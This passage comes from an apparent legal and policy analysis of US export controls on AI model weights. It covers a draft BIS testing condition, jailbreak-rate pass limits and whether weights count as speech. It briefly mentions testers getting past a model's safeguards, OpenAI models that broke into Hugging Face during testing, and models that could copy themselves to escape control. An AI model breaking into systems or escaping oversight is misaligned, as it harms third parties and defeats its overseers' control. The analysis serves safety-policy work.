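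The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the sale apart from its fee. It can test a sample from each batch, but must choose the sample itself. It then certifies that figures such as the chip's processing power and memory bandwidth are no higher than the exporter stated. The exporter can get its license before filing the certificate, as long as BIS has the certificate before the chips leave. BIS can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason".

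BIS cited its powers under ECRA for this rule, including the power to take other necessary action. It evidently believes Congress lets it make an export depend on a private laboratory's test of the item, which is most of the authority it would need to do the same for AI models.

The chip tests are much simpler than model evaluations, though. The rule requires laboratories to certify only technical specifications, although BIS's press release described the tests as verifying the chips' "performance and security". Two competent laboratories should measure about the same memory bandwidth on the same chip. But they could easily disagree about whether a model gives a novice serious help with a pathogen, because the answer depends on which tasks they choose, how skilled the testers are and how long they keep trying.

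### Approved data centers

In October 2024, BIS created a program that let approved data centers abroad receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their cybersecurity, staff vetting and physical security, and normally list their current and potential customers. They also had to accept on-site reviews by American officials. BIS and other departments considered whether the host government had given assurances about how the data center would use the technology. Approved operators reported to BIS twice a year.

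This program resembles AI testing in two useful ways. BIS could tailor the conditions to each data center's risk, and officials could return later to check. But they inspected the building, staff and customers rather than the models, even though BIS was worried about what the models could do.

BIS could also attach a testing condition to chip licenses now, while it has no license requirement for weights. Exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia and Brazil since November 2026, and BIS could make that license conditional on the data center hosting only tested models. BIS would have to explain how the tests relate to the risk of exporting the chips, and the condition would not cover many of the most likely hosts, because American-owned companies are exempt.

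### Whether testing serves the purposes of export control

The main legal objection is that BIS would be using export licenses to regulate product safety. ECRA's statement of policy (U.S. Code, 2018) lets officials use their authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" it lists. Congress presumably meant that controls must fit the list as a whole, since few controls could serve every objective, from military superiority to human rights. Even then, the list covers dangers such as weapons programs, terrorism and attacks on infrastructure, so a developer could argue that BIS was using the export as a pretext for tests it wanted every model to pass.

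BIS could reply that the danger of diversion depends on the item. Little harm follows if a criminal gang steals a model that can only summarize contracts, but many people could die if the model can guide the gang through making a nerve agent. BIS can't tell which kind it is licensing unless someone finds out what the model can do. Safeguards also matter if the danger comes from a foreign customer rather than a thief, as Commerce seems to have accepted in June.

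The reply is convincing for tests of what a model can do without safeguards, but weaker for tests of the safeguards. Copying weights to Frankfurt mainly adds a risk that someone will steal them there, and a thief can remove the safeguards. German customers could already use the same model, with the same safeguards, on a server in Virginia. A better argument for BIS is that a license authorizes a particular end use as well as a transfer, so if the developer wants permission to host a model for the public abroad, BIS can reasonably ask what the public will be able to get from it.

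Whether BIS can justify a test also depends on what the test is for. Tests for help with biological weapons fit the objective of preventing the spread of those weapons, and tests for hacking fit the objective on critical infrastructure. BIS might even justify testing whether a model helps a government track dissidents, because Congress included protecting human rights among the objectives. It would struggle to justify tests for bad medical advice or for encouraging self-harm.

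Tests of whether a model might escape human control are harder to tie to the objectives, which mostly concern what people and governments do. BIS's best argument would be that a license limits where the weights may go and who may have them, and a model that could copy itself to another server would make those limits ineffective.

BIS has interpreted its purposes broadly before. The January 2026 chip rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay orders from American customers. It also caps the computing power they can send to China and Macau in a given product at half of what they have shipped to customers in the United States. Cremean argues that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions and that controls on AI should be narrow. A court might therefore accept a broad set of tests, but BIS would be safer limiting them to weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

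### A draft condition

Suppose a Californian developer has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold in the January 2025 rule. It wants to host copies in its own data centers in Germany and Japan. BIS requires a license for both, and no exception applies. The license might include this condition:

1. The developer may not export the weights until an evaluator has tested whether the model can seriously help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure through a computer network.
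2. The evaluator is CAISI or a private laboratory that BIS assigns. A private laboratory may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee.
3. The developer gives the evaluator two versions of the model: the one it plans to host and one without safeguards.
4. The evaluator fixes 100 tasks in each area before testing. The model passes if, in both areas, the version without safeguards completes at most five more tasks than the best open-weight model. Otherwise it passes only if the data centers meet BIS's security standards and at most 4 of 1,000 varied attempts to get past the hosted version's safeguards succeed.
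5. The evaluator reports within 21 days of receiving both versions. BIS may extend this once, by 14 days, if it gives written reasons. If the developer has cooperated and the evaluator still hasn't reported, the developer may export.
6. The developer runs a short test, chosen by the evaluator, on every update. If the score rises by more than a set amount, or the developer weakens a safeguard, the evaluator has ten days to retest the model before the update goes abroad.
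7. The evaluator keeps the weights, tasks and detailed results confidential. BIS publishes only whether the model passed. The developer may not train the model on the tasks.
8. If the model fails, BIS gives its reasons within five days. The developer then has 20 days to fix the problem and ask for a retest. It has 45 days to appeal a final refusal.

Clause 3 calls for two versions because a thief could remove the safeguards, while a customer would have to get past them. So if the model is dangerous without safeguards, clause 4 requires both a secure building and safeguards that work.

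Clause 4 compares the model with open ones because Congress wrote in ECRA that American controls are less effective when the same item is widely available from foreign sources. The standard would loosen as open models improved, just as the effective threshold in the January 2025 rule would have.

The limit on successful attacks can't be zero. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so every model would fail if the testers tried for long enough. With a limit of 4 successes in 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of passing would be:

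- about 3 percent for a model that gives way in 1 percent of attempts
- about 95 percent for a model that gives way in 0.2 percent of attempts

The evaluator would still need to vary its methods, and the numerical limits are somewhat arbitrary. BIS would have to set them, and it might choose a stricter limit for biological weapons than for hacking.

Under the encryption rules, BIS requires a new review when an exporter changes how the encryption works, but not for ordinary patches and upgrades. Clause 6 departs from this by using the model's score rather than the size of the change, because a small update can greatly improve a model's hacking ability. BIS would also have to define the licensed item to include later updates, or the developer might need a replacement license every time it changed the weights.

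### The draft against the normal timetable

If every stage takes as long as BIS allows, the steps in a license review add up to exactly 90 days. The draft lets testing start on the day BIS registers the application, so that the two can run side by side:

| Day | License review | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | BIS registers the application | Evaluator receives both versions |
| 9 | BIS refers it to other departments | Testing continues |
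| 21 | Other departments review it | Report due |
| 35 | Other departments review it | Report due if BIS extended the deadline |
| 39 | Other departments' recommendations due | |
| 53 | A committee chair settles any disagreement | |
| 56 | Departments can still appeal | Result of a retest due, if the model failed on day 21 |
| 90 | BIS has resolved the application or sent it to the President | |

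Officials would normally have the report before they had to recommend a decision. Without an extension, the report would also arrive within the 30 days Congress suggested as a general target for license decisions. Three weeks is short but not absurd. Fable was back online in less time than that after the June order, although government testers already knew the model.

### How the condition could fail

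BIS could easily make the condition unworkable by wording clause 4 vaguely. If the clause required only "adequate safeguards", a developer couldn't check before applying whether its model would pass, and two evaluators could reach opposite conclusions from the same results. Officials could also keep asking for more, and BIS would find it hard to prove that anyone had violated the condition.

Without the deadline in clause 5, the normal 90-day limit would give the developer little protection, because BIS can pause the count. If BIS grants the license first and requires the test afterward, the limit no longer applies, so a developer could hold a valid license for months without being able to use it and might have a newer model to sell by then.

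Because of the deadline, a dangerous model could be exported untested if the evaluator was late. BIS could instead bar the export until the report arrived, but officials would then have less reason to hurry. The draft follows the encryption rules on this point. If a model had already shown alarming results, BIS would probably want to suspend the license, which it can do without notice.

Too few evaluators would make either default work badly. Suppose six developers each want to export four new models a year, and each model has two updates that need a retest. That makes 24 full tests of 21 days and 48 retests of ten days. If CAISI had two teams that worked every day of the year, the totals would be:

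24 × 21 + 48 × 10 = 984 days of work needed

2 × 365 = 730 days of work available

After a year, the teams would be 254 days of work behind, and a new model would wait about four months for its test to begin. Under the draft, its developer could export it long before then without any test. If BIS reversed the default, the developer would lose four months because of a staffing problem. Private laboratories could help, but few people know enough about both AI and biological weapons, and many of those who do are not American.

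### Export rules as an obstacle to testing

Export controls can make it harder to use foreign experts in safety testing. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that a test may lead a model to produce unpublished instructions for making a toxin such as ricin, which can count as controlled technology. If an American tester in Washington sends those results to a British colleague in California, the tester has made a deemed export to Britain. A license can take a month or more, but developers often want to finish testing within weeks, so they may use only American testers or test less.

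BIS's rules make the problem narrower than this suggests. Companies don't need a BIS license to share certain biological technology with members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Britain and most other Western allies belong to it. For experts from other countries, BIS can issue licenses that last several years and cover repeated exchanges.

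The State Department's rules are stricter. They cover biological agents designed or modified for military use, and the exemptions for Australia, Britain and Canada don't apply to information about these agents. Even an informal conversation with a Canadian about how a model could help weaponize anthrax might need the department's permission. BIS couldn't waive that requirement in its own licenses.

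American testers may also face legal risk, because BIS prohibits Americans anywhere from knowingly providing services that "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. A tester who persuades a model to explain how to modify a pathogen is trying to prevent such weapons, and Bloomfield and colleagues think the rule shouldn't apply. But they want BIS to confirm this, since a tester who guessed wrong could go to prison.

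They offer limited evidence that the rules have reduced testing. They give hypothetical examples but don't identify an evaluation that a company abandoned. They do cite OpenAI, which told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorization covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. They also see a benefit in the rules, because a developer that could be liable for what its model tells foreigners has a reason to test it.

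A new license requirement for weights could make the problem worse, since a foreign tester who received a copy might need a license for the weights as well as the results. BIS could partly solve this by naming the evaluator in the developer's license, because a license to release technology to an organization normally also covers the organization's permanent foreign employees at the approved site. Visiting academics and temporary contractors would need separate permission.

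BIS should also avoid copying the chip rule's requirement that an American laboratory do the testing in the United States. That would exclude Britain's AI Security Institute, whose testers got past Fable's safeguards in June. The draft leaves the requirement out, but foreign experts would still have to wait a month for their own license before joining the first test, because testing starts when the developer applies, before any license exists that could name the evaluator. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a license exception for testing by approved organizations, which would remove this wait. The organizations could limit testing to experts from low-risk countries, screen staff, keep records for officials and accept audits.

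## Whether controlling weights restricts speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, a rule or order that keeps people from speaking until an official allows it. If model weights are speech, requiring a license that BIS grants only after a successful test could be a prior restraint. No court seems to have ruled on weights yet. The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when three Americans sued over the requirement to get a license before exporting encryption programs.

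### The encryption cases

Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by the security writer Bruce Schneier that includes printed encryption programs. In 1994 the State Department told Karn that the book needed no license but that a floppy disk holding the same programs did. Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled for the government in *Karn v. Department of State*. The judge assumed that the programs were speech but upheld the control because officials were worried that foreign intelligence targets would use the disk to hide their messages, a concern unrelated to any idea in the code. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over encryption licensing. Karn never got a final ruling, and the 1996 decision binds no other court.

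Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing part. Bernstein wanted to show how such a system could work and to make a point about export rules that seemed absurd. The State Department required a license for the code, a plain-English version of it, and an academic paper about it, though it later dropped its claim over the paper.

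In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer. The majority replied that, by this reasoning, even "one drop" of function would end a program's protection as speech.

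They then held the licensing system unconstitutional. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and no more specific standard applied. They had 90 days to decide, but the limit did not apply if they referred the application to the President. Internal appeals had no firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a final refusal in court.

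That opinion has no legal force today. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 in a brief order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. Those judges never ruled, because the government loosened its encryption rules and let Bernstein post Snuffle. Other courts have still cited the opinion's reasoning.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a license for an electronic copy. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people can't. It did not decide whether the license requirement was lawful, and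 sent the case back to a lower court because the department had just changed its rules. The holding on source code still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

All three cases concerned source code. The Ninth Circuit expressly gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form, because Snuffle didn't involve any. Since the government relaxed its rules before the appeals ended, no surviving appellate decision from that period settles when an export license for software violates the First Amendment.

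### Later cases on functional code

Judges have since become more willing to treat code as speech while still letting the government regulate what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine for posting a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. In a ruling that is still in force, the federal appeals court in New York accepted that the program was speech. But it upheld an order to take the program down, because the copyright law behind the order targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs and affected expression only incidentally.

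*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) lists several similar results. An engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, and a federal court in Arizona refused to dismiss the charges. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the same copyright law under which the magazine had lost. That court's reasoning matters here because companies have tended to challenge export controls there.

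The closest cases to AI weights may be those about files for printing guns. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down files for a plastic pistol called the Liberator, because posting them online might be an unlicensed export. The company sued in *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* and asked to publish the files during the case. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, refused in 2016. It reasoned that foreigners would keep the files forever even if the government eventually won, while the company would suffer only a delay. The court did not decide whether the files were speech, and the parties settled in 2018.

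A court could easily reason this way about weights, because nobody can take back a model once it is published. Even a developer with a good speech claim might therefore lose the early stage of a lawsuit, and with it the months when its model is worth most.

Defense Distributed then challenged a New Jersey law that made it a crime to send such files to residents who were not licensed gun manufacturers. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Some of the company's files were ready to load into a printer, while others were design files or ordinary text, but its complaint didn't say which of the technical files were which. The company had declined a lower court's offer to let it add the missing facts, so it lost.

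According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision improves technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code if they can show that it is expressive. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". If the Court held that it does, an AI developer would have much less to prove.

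### Whether weights are like source code

The argument that weights are speech has three steps:

1. Code can be speech.
2. Weights are like code.
3. Therefore, requiring a license to distribute weights is a prior restraint.

The first step is fairly well established after *Junger* and *Corley*. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), Mozilla and others relied on these precedents in joint comments to the Commerce Department, and warned that export controls on publishing weights might obstruct scientific discussion.

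Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, disputes the second step. People write and read source code, but training produces weights, and even an expert sees them as a very long list of numbers. Rozenshtein prints the code for a toy model next to its weights to show the difference. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but nobody can say what the numbers mean without running the model or analyzing it by computer. People use the weights mainly to control what a machine does.

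Mark and Scher agree that weights resemble object code, but they think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running models, because engineers write and discuss those algorithms. BIS would therefore be wise to limit any control to the weights and exclude research papers and training code.

The comparison with object code is good but doesn't settle whether controlling weights restricts speech, because a file can be unreadable and still carry speech. Nobody reads the numbers in a digital recording of a song, yet a law against distributing the recording would restrict speech. Weights differ from a recording of a musician's performance because they produce answers that the model's developer never composed and often couldn't predict.

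*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) tries to close this gap by pointing to the developer's choices about training data, the aims of training and what the model should refuse. It compares these choices to the editing that the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies select and arrange posts. The argument is stronger for deliberate choices, such as how a model discusses abortion, than for a model's unexpected skill at finding software flaws, which the developer may discover only by testing. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also warned in *Moody* that the link to human expression may weaken when a company hands editorial decisions to an AI system.

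A better argument for treating weights as speech is that researchers publish them to communicate their work. A paper may claim that a model has learned to represent dates in a particular way, and other scientists need the weights to check. The Ninth Circuit similarly considered it important that cryptographers could compile Bernstein's code and test his idea.

Rozenshtein anticipates part of this by comparing weights with scientific data, such as seismograph output, and answers that weights are mainly used to run a model. He also borrows an objection from the law professor Orin Kerr, who argues that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If every object counted as a statement about itself, the First Amendment would cover every object.

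Kerr's objection defeats the claim that all weights are speech, but a university laboratory that releases a model with a paper about its inner workings can still show an actual expressive use, which might satisfy the Third Circuit's test. A company that sends an undocumented file to a customer would have much less expressive use to allege. A court could therefore rule differently on the same kind of file, depending on who distributes it and why.

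The First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The ruling rested on Americans' right to read the material, so the foreign authors' rights didn't matter. Barthold applies the same reasoning to answers from an AI model.

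Export controls complicate this, because the listener is often a foreigner. The Supreme Court has said that foreign citizens outside the United States have no rights under the Constitution, so a Canadian lawyer in Toronto has no First Amendment right to a model's answers, though a Brazilian student in Chicago does have free-speech rights. According to the withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein*, an American speaker keeps the right to address people abroad. On that view, a developer could object on its own behalf if the weights or answers were its speech.

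Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use AI models, just as the government couldn't ban a video game because nobody reads its object code. But he answers that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That answer was good in 2024, but it is weaker if Commerce also controls hosted access, as it did in June 2026, when Americans, too, lost access to Fable.

The argument that some releases of weights are expressive seems fairly strong, though the broader argument that weights in general are speech seems weak. BIS therefore could not safely write a rule covering every release on the assumption that the First Amendment never applies.

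### What BIS would have to show

The answer determines how hard a court looks at the rule:

| Court's view | What the government needs |
|---|---|
| The weights are not speech | Nothing under the First Amendment |
| They are speech, but the rule targets what they can do | An important interest and a rule that doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary |
| The rule targets what a model says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule |
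| The license gives officials power over speech before it happens | Clear standards and court review, and perhaps the full *Freedman* safeguards, in addition to a good reason |

If weights aren't speech, BIS needs to worry only about its powers under ECRA and about other constitutional rules, such as due process.

The second row describes intermediate scrutiny, which is probably the most likely standard if a court treats weights as speech. Preventing cyberattacks and biological weapons is an important interest. But the Sixth Circuit noted in *Junger* that the government must also show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", and that its rule will directly reduce them. Test results would help show both. BIS would have to defend the testing requirement before it had results for the new model, but it could use evidence from earlier models.

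The government would find it harder to show that the rule reduces harm if a foreign open model already gave attackers the same help. This objection would be easier to answer under a standard that compares a model with the best open one, as the draft license condition for the Californian developer did.

Strict scrutiny, the third row, could apply if a court thinks the test evaluates a model's words. The Institute for Law & AI notes that laws rarely survive this standard. Mark and Scher see a real chance that a court would apply it to safety tests, since a test for biological weapons examines the text a model produces. Testing whether the model can break into a mock network looks more like testing conduct. Mark and Scher think a narrow rule about weapons could survive even strict scrutiny, which seems plausible for instructions that give serious help in causing mass deaths. A required test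 for political bias would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny.

BIS could more easily require developers to report results they already have. Courts are relatively lenient when the government makes companies disclose plain facts about their products, although they developed that approach for disclosures to consumers rather than officials.

### The Freedman safeguards

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before anyone could show them. The Supreme Court allowed such review only under strict procedural rules. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, it must go to court itself and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly.

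The Court later gave some idea of what "short" means. In 1968 it rejected a Chicago film ordinance that let officials take 50 to 57 days before anyone went to court. In 1971 it let customs officers seize obscene pictures at the border only if the government began court proceedings within 14 days and the trial court finished within 60.

BIS's normal process would fail this test because its 90-day limit is still not firm and ECRA removes most ordinary court review. The Ninth Circuit found largely the same faults in 1999. A court might allow more time to review model weights than to review a film, which a censor can watch in an afternoon, but it would probably still require a fixed limit.

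The full safeguards may not apply, though. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for rallies, the Court held that officials don't have to go to court if a permit system is neutral about what people say. The system must still have standards definite enough to guide officials' decisions, and applicants must have access to effective court review. The panel in *Bernstein* had thought the government's purpose didn't matter in such cases, so *Thomas* weakens that part of its reasoning.

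Some justices have also excused the government from going to court when the applicant is a business with a strong reason to sue. It looks doubtful that AI companies can be relied on to sue, since Anthropic didn't sue over the June order.

### How courts treat national-security reasons

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They used intermediate scrutiny because the government's aim of preventing China from collecting data on 170 million American users was unrelated to what people said on the app. The Court gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about a foreign threat and did not require proof that China had already misused the data.

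This would help BIS a good deal. A court could likewise assume that weights are speech without deciding the question, find that BIS was worried about theft and misuse, and uphold a testing requirement. The judge in *Karn* took a similar approach.

But Congress wrote the TikTok law after years of investigation, and named the company and the foreign government it was worried about. In June 2026 Commerce acted alone, in a private letter that gave no supporting facts. The TikTok law also didn't require anyone to get a license before speaking, and the Court did not discuss *Freedman*. A court can defer to officials about how dangerous a model is and still require them to decide quickly and give reasons.

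Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar an American group from teaching two designated terrorist organizations how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government didn't have to show that the lessons would lead to a particular attack. Mark and Scher argue that releasing a dangerous open model would similarly give terrorists a resource.

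The comparison with *Holder* is weaker for publicly posted weights, because the law in that case covered only support given to listed foreign terrorist groups or coordinated with them. The Court stressed that Americans could still speak independently. Posting a model for everyone is more like independent speech, whereas sending weights to a listed group would fit *Holder* closely.

### Vagle's proposal

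The Supreme Court could take years to decide whether weights are speech. In October 2026, Vagle proposed that lawmakers include First Amendment protections in any system for licensing weights without waiting for that decision, and regardless of how the Court would rule. Mark and Scher give a practical reason for a similar approach. If lawmakers assume strong protection from the start, they are less likely to lose in court after building the system.

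In the draft condition for the Californian developer, the *Freedman* safeguards would mean at least three changes:

- BIS would have to decide within 60 days of the application, including any time with the President. If it didn't, the developer could export. A retest after a failed first test was due on day 56, so officials would have four days to consider it.
- BIS could refuse a license only because the model had failed the published test or the data centers were not secure, and not for unspecified reasons of national security.
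- After a refusal, the government would have 14 days to ask a federal court to confirm it. It would have to prove that the model had failed a valid test. A judge could examine classified evidence in private.

BIS could adopt the deadline and the narrower grounds for refusal by regulation. It would probably need Congress for the court proceedings.

The main drawback of *Freedman* is that speech goes ahead if officials miss a deadline. A bad film released this way does limited damage, but a dangerous model might reach a server that thieves can break into, and nobody can take back a stolen copy. If courts later hold that weights aren't speech, the government will have accepted this risk to protect a right that didn't exist. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by letting a judge briefly extend the deadline when early test results are alarming.

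The other safeguards are easier to defend, even without a free-speech argument. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants mandatory disclosures and access to the courts whenever the government restricts an AI model. Its main concern is that a president could have sole control over the industry.

### Private weights, hosted access and public release

A First Amendment challenge to BIS's controls would be weakest when a developer copies private weights to its own server in Frankfurt. The company is moving a file between its own computers, and nobody receives a message, so it would struggle to show any expressive use under the Third Circuit's test. A testing condition on this transfer would probably either face no First Amendment scrutiny or survive intermediate scrutiny. The developer would have a better claim if it were sending the weights to a German university for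 a joint paper, so BIS might offer faster review for research transfers.

Hosted access raises a different problem, because users receive text rather than weights. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects what people write with a model's help, as it protects what they write with other tools. An order that cuts off millions of users therefore looks more like a restriction on speech than a rule about copying a file, even if weights themselves are unprotected. Commerce could reply that its June order covered only foreign persons, but in practice Americans lost access too, and some of the foreign persons were in the United States, where they have speech rights.

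Tests of a hosted model's safeguards also come closer to regulating content, since the developer passes by making the model refuse certain requests. BIS's testing requirement would be easier to defend if it covered a short list of grave harms and let the developer choose how the model refuses. BIS should also let the existing version stay online during the test unless there is evidence of serious danger, because a sudden shutdown would interrupt work users have already begun, which is worse than the inconvenience of a delayed launch.

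A license requirement for public release would face the strongest challenge. BIS would first have to change its exclusion for published technology, and would then be treating an upload to a public website as an export, as the government did in *Bernstein*. Americans would lose access to the files along with foreigners, and some of the developers it covered would be publishing research or taking part in a political argument about open AI. The *Freedman* safeguards would matter most here, and BIS should expect a court to demand them.

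An outright ban on publishing would be even harder to justify. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government must show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge did block a magazine article about hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The government would have the same difficulty blocking the release of weights if a comparable model were already online.

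Requiring developers to file test results and wait a few weeks before uploading weights would be easier to defend than a ban or an open-ended license. Officials could not refuse permission, but if the results were alarming, they could use the waiting period to ask a judge to stop the release.

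## What a testing condition would reach and what it would miss

If BIS adopts the draft condition for the Californian developer and the courts uphold it, the amount of testing that follows will depend on how much of companies' work with their models involves a licensed transfer. Much of a frontier developer's business involves such transfers, but a company can use an untested model internally or launch one only for Americans without needing a license.

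### Where the pressure comes from

Frontier developers have foreign customers, servers and staff, so a license requirement can stop a whole product even though BIS has no power over the domestic part. Commerce's June 2026 order covered only foreign persons, but Anthropic withdrew both models everywhere because it couldn't tell which users were foreign.

A testing condition may matter as much for a developer's staff as for its customers. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading American labs at up to 70 percent, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would deny most of the engineers access to their own models. That conclusion is too strong, because U.S. citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the EAR, wherever they were born. But even if only a quarter of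 a developer's 2,000 technical staff were foreign persons, the company would have to keep 500 people away from its newest model.

BIS probably has less leverage over weights sent to servers abroad. If hosted access is not an export, a developer can serve customers in Germany from servers in Virginia without exporting the weights, and would mainly lose those who insist on keeping their data in Europe.

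The pressure will also weaken as developers learn to identify their users, which every developer has had a reason to do since June. A developer that can tell which users are foreign could stop serving them for a while and keep the rest.

### Uses that need no license

The table compares two versions of the rule. Under the narrow version, a developer needs a license only to copy unpublished weights abroad. The broad version also treats hosted access by foreign persons as an export.

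| Use of an untested American model | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| US staff use it inside the company | No license | No license |
| Foreign staff in California use it without receiving the weights | No license | License |
| The developer launches it for US persons only | No license | No license |
| The developer launches it worldwide from Virginia | No license | License |
| The developer hosts a copy in Frankfurt | License | License |
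| The developer posts the weights publicly | No license, unless BIS changes its exclusion | No license, unless BIS changes its exclusion |

The gap in the first row may be the most serious. A developer can finish training a model in Texas and have its American staff use it the same day to write code or design experiments for the next model. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes this use of AI to build AI as a spectrum. At one end is ordinary programming, which labs have long used models for. At the other are models that build their successors without human help, which are not yet possible but may be close. An export condition would apply only when the company wanted to send the model abroad, and by then the model might have written much of the code for its replacement. Accidents can also happen before export. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still being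 tested, and that testing did not require an export license.

A launch for Americans only would need some kind of identity check, which would put off customers. But a developer wouldn't have to give up foreign sales for long. It could launch at home on the day it applied for the license, let the evaluator work for 21 days, and launch abroad afterward. If 40 percent of a model's sales over a year came from abroad, the delay would cost about:

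0.40 × 21 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percent of the year's sales

That cost is low enough for most developers to accept the test, since failing to get a license would cost them the whole 40 percent. It is also too low to give them much reason to delay the American launch. An American who wanted help making a nerve agent could then use the model for three weeks before anyone had finished testing it.

A testing condition would mostly miss foreign models such as Kimi K3, and it could also miss models that American developers train abroad. If an American company trained its next model in Norway, the weights would be created there, and the provision that used to bring such weights under American jurisdiction was removed along with 4E091. BIS could restore that provision, or control the code and chips that the company sends to Norway.

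Chip controls probably do more than a testing condition to limit foreign models. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double America's lead in computing power in 2027, from six times China's to twelve times. Chip controls affect how soon a Chinese company can build a dangerous model, but they don't make the company test it.

The last gap comes from any threshold based on training compute. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and better methods cut the compute needed for it by two-thirds each year. A year later, a developer could reproduce it without cheating, using about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, well under the limit in the January 2025 rule. BIS could lower the threshold every year, but the rule would then cover many harmless models as well.

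### What the June order cost

The clearest harm was the 18-day loss of service. There seems to be no public estimate of the total cost to customers, and Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit before a court could examine the harm it claimed.

Competitors quickly used the order in their advertising. Besides Z.ai's promotion of GLM-5.2, Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the Japanese company Sakana, which advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defense contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate". These statements show that companies expected foreign buyers to worry about being cut off, but not how many buyers switched.

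Graylin and Rosenwasser also report usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. But the article appeared on July 1, less than three weeks after the order, so nearly all of that growth must have come before the order. The data also leaves out customers who buy directly from a developer.

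Another common figure has the same problem. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year, but adds that downloads don't necessarily turn into products or revenue. In December 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues) was already describing "widespread global adoption" of Chinese open-weight models. People had many other reasons to use them, such as price.

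The reaction of allied governments is harder to judge. More than a year before the order, Hoefer (2025) warned in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul* that unpredictable American controls might lead allies to develop AI "insulated from US influence". After the order, allied politicians called access to frontier AI critical infrastructure, in effect arguing for a supply that Washington can't shut off. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the loss of trust will be hard to repair, and note that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen. But national models take time to build, so these two are poor evidence of the effect of a decision made two weeks before the article. Better evidence would be a change in government budgets, or in foreign customers' spending with American developers compared with the earlier trend.

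A testing condition announced in advance should cause much less resentment among allies, because it would delay a new model rather than take away one that a hospital in Denmark already relied on. Some resentment would remain because allies would have to wait for the test while Americans used each new model, whereas a domestic testing law would make everyone wait equally.

### China's Announcement No. 48

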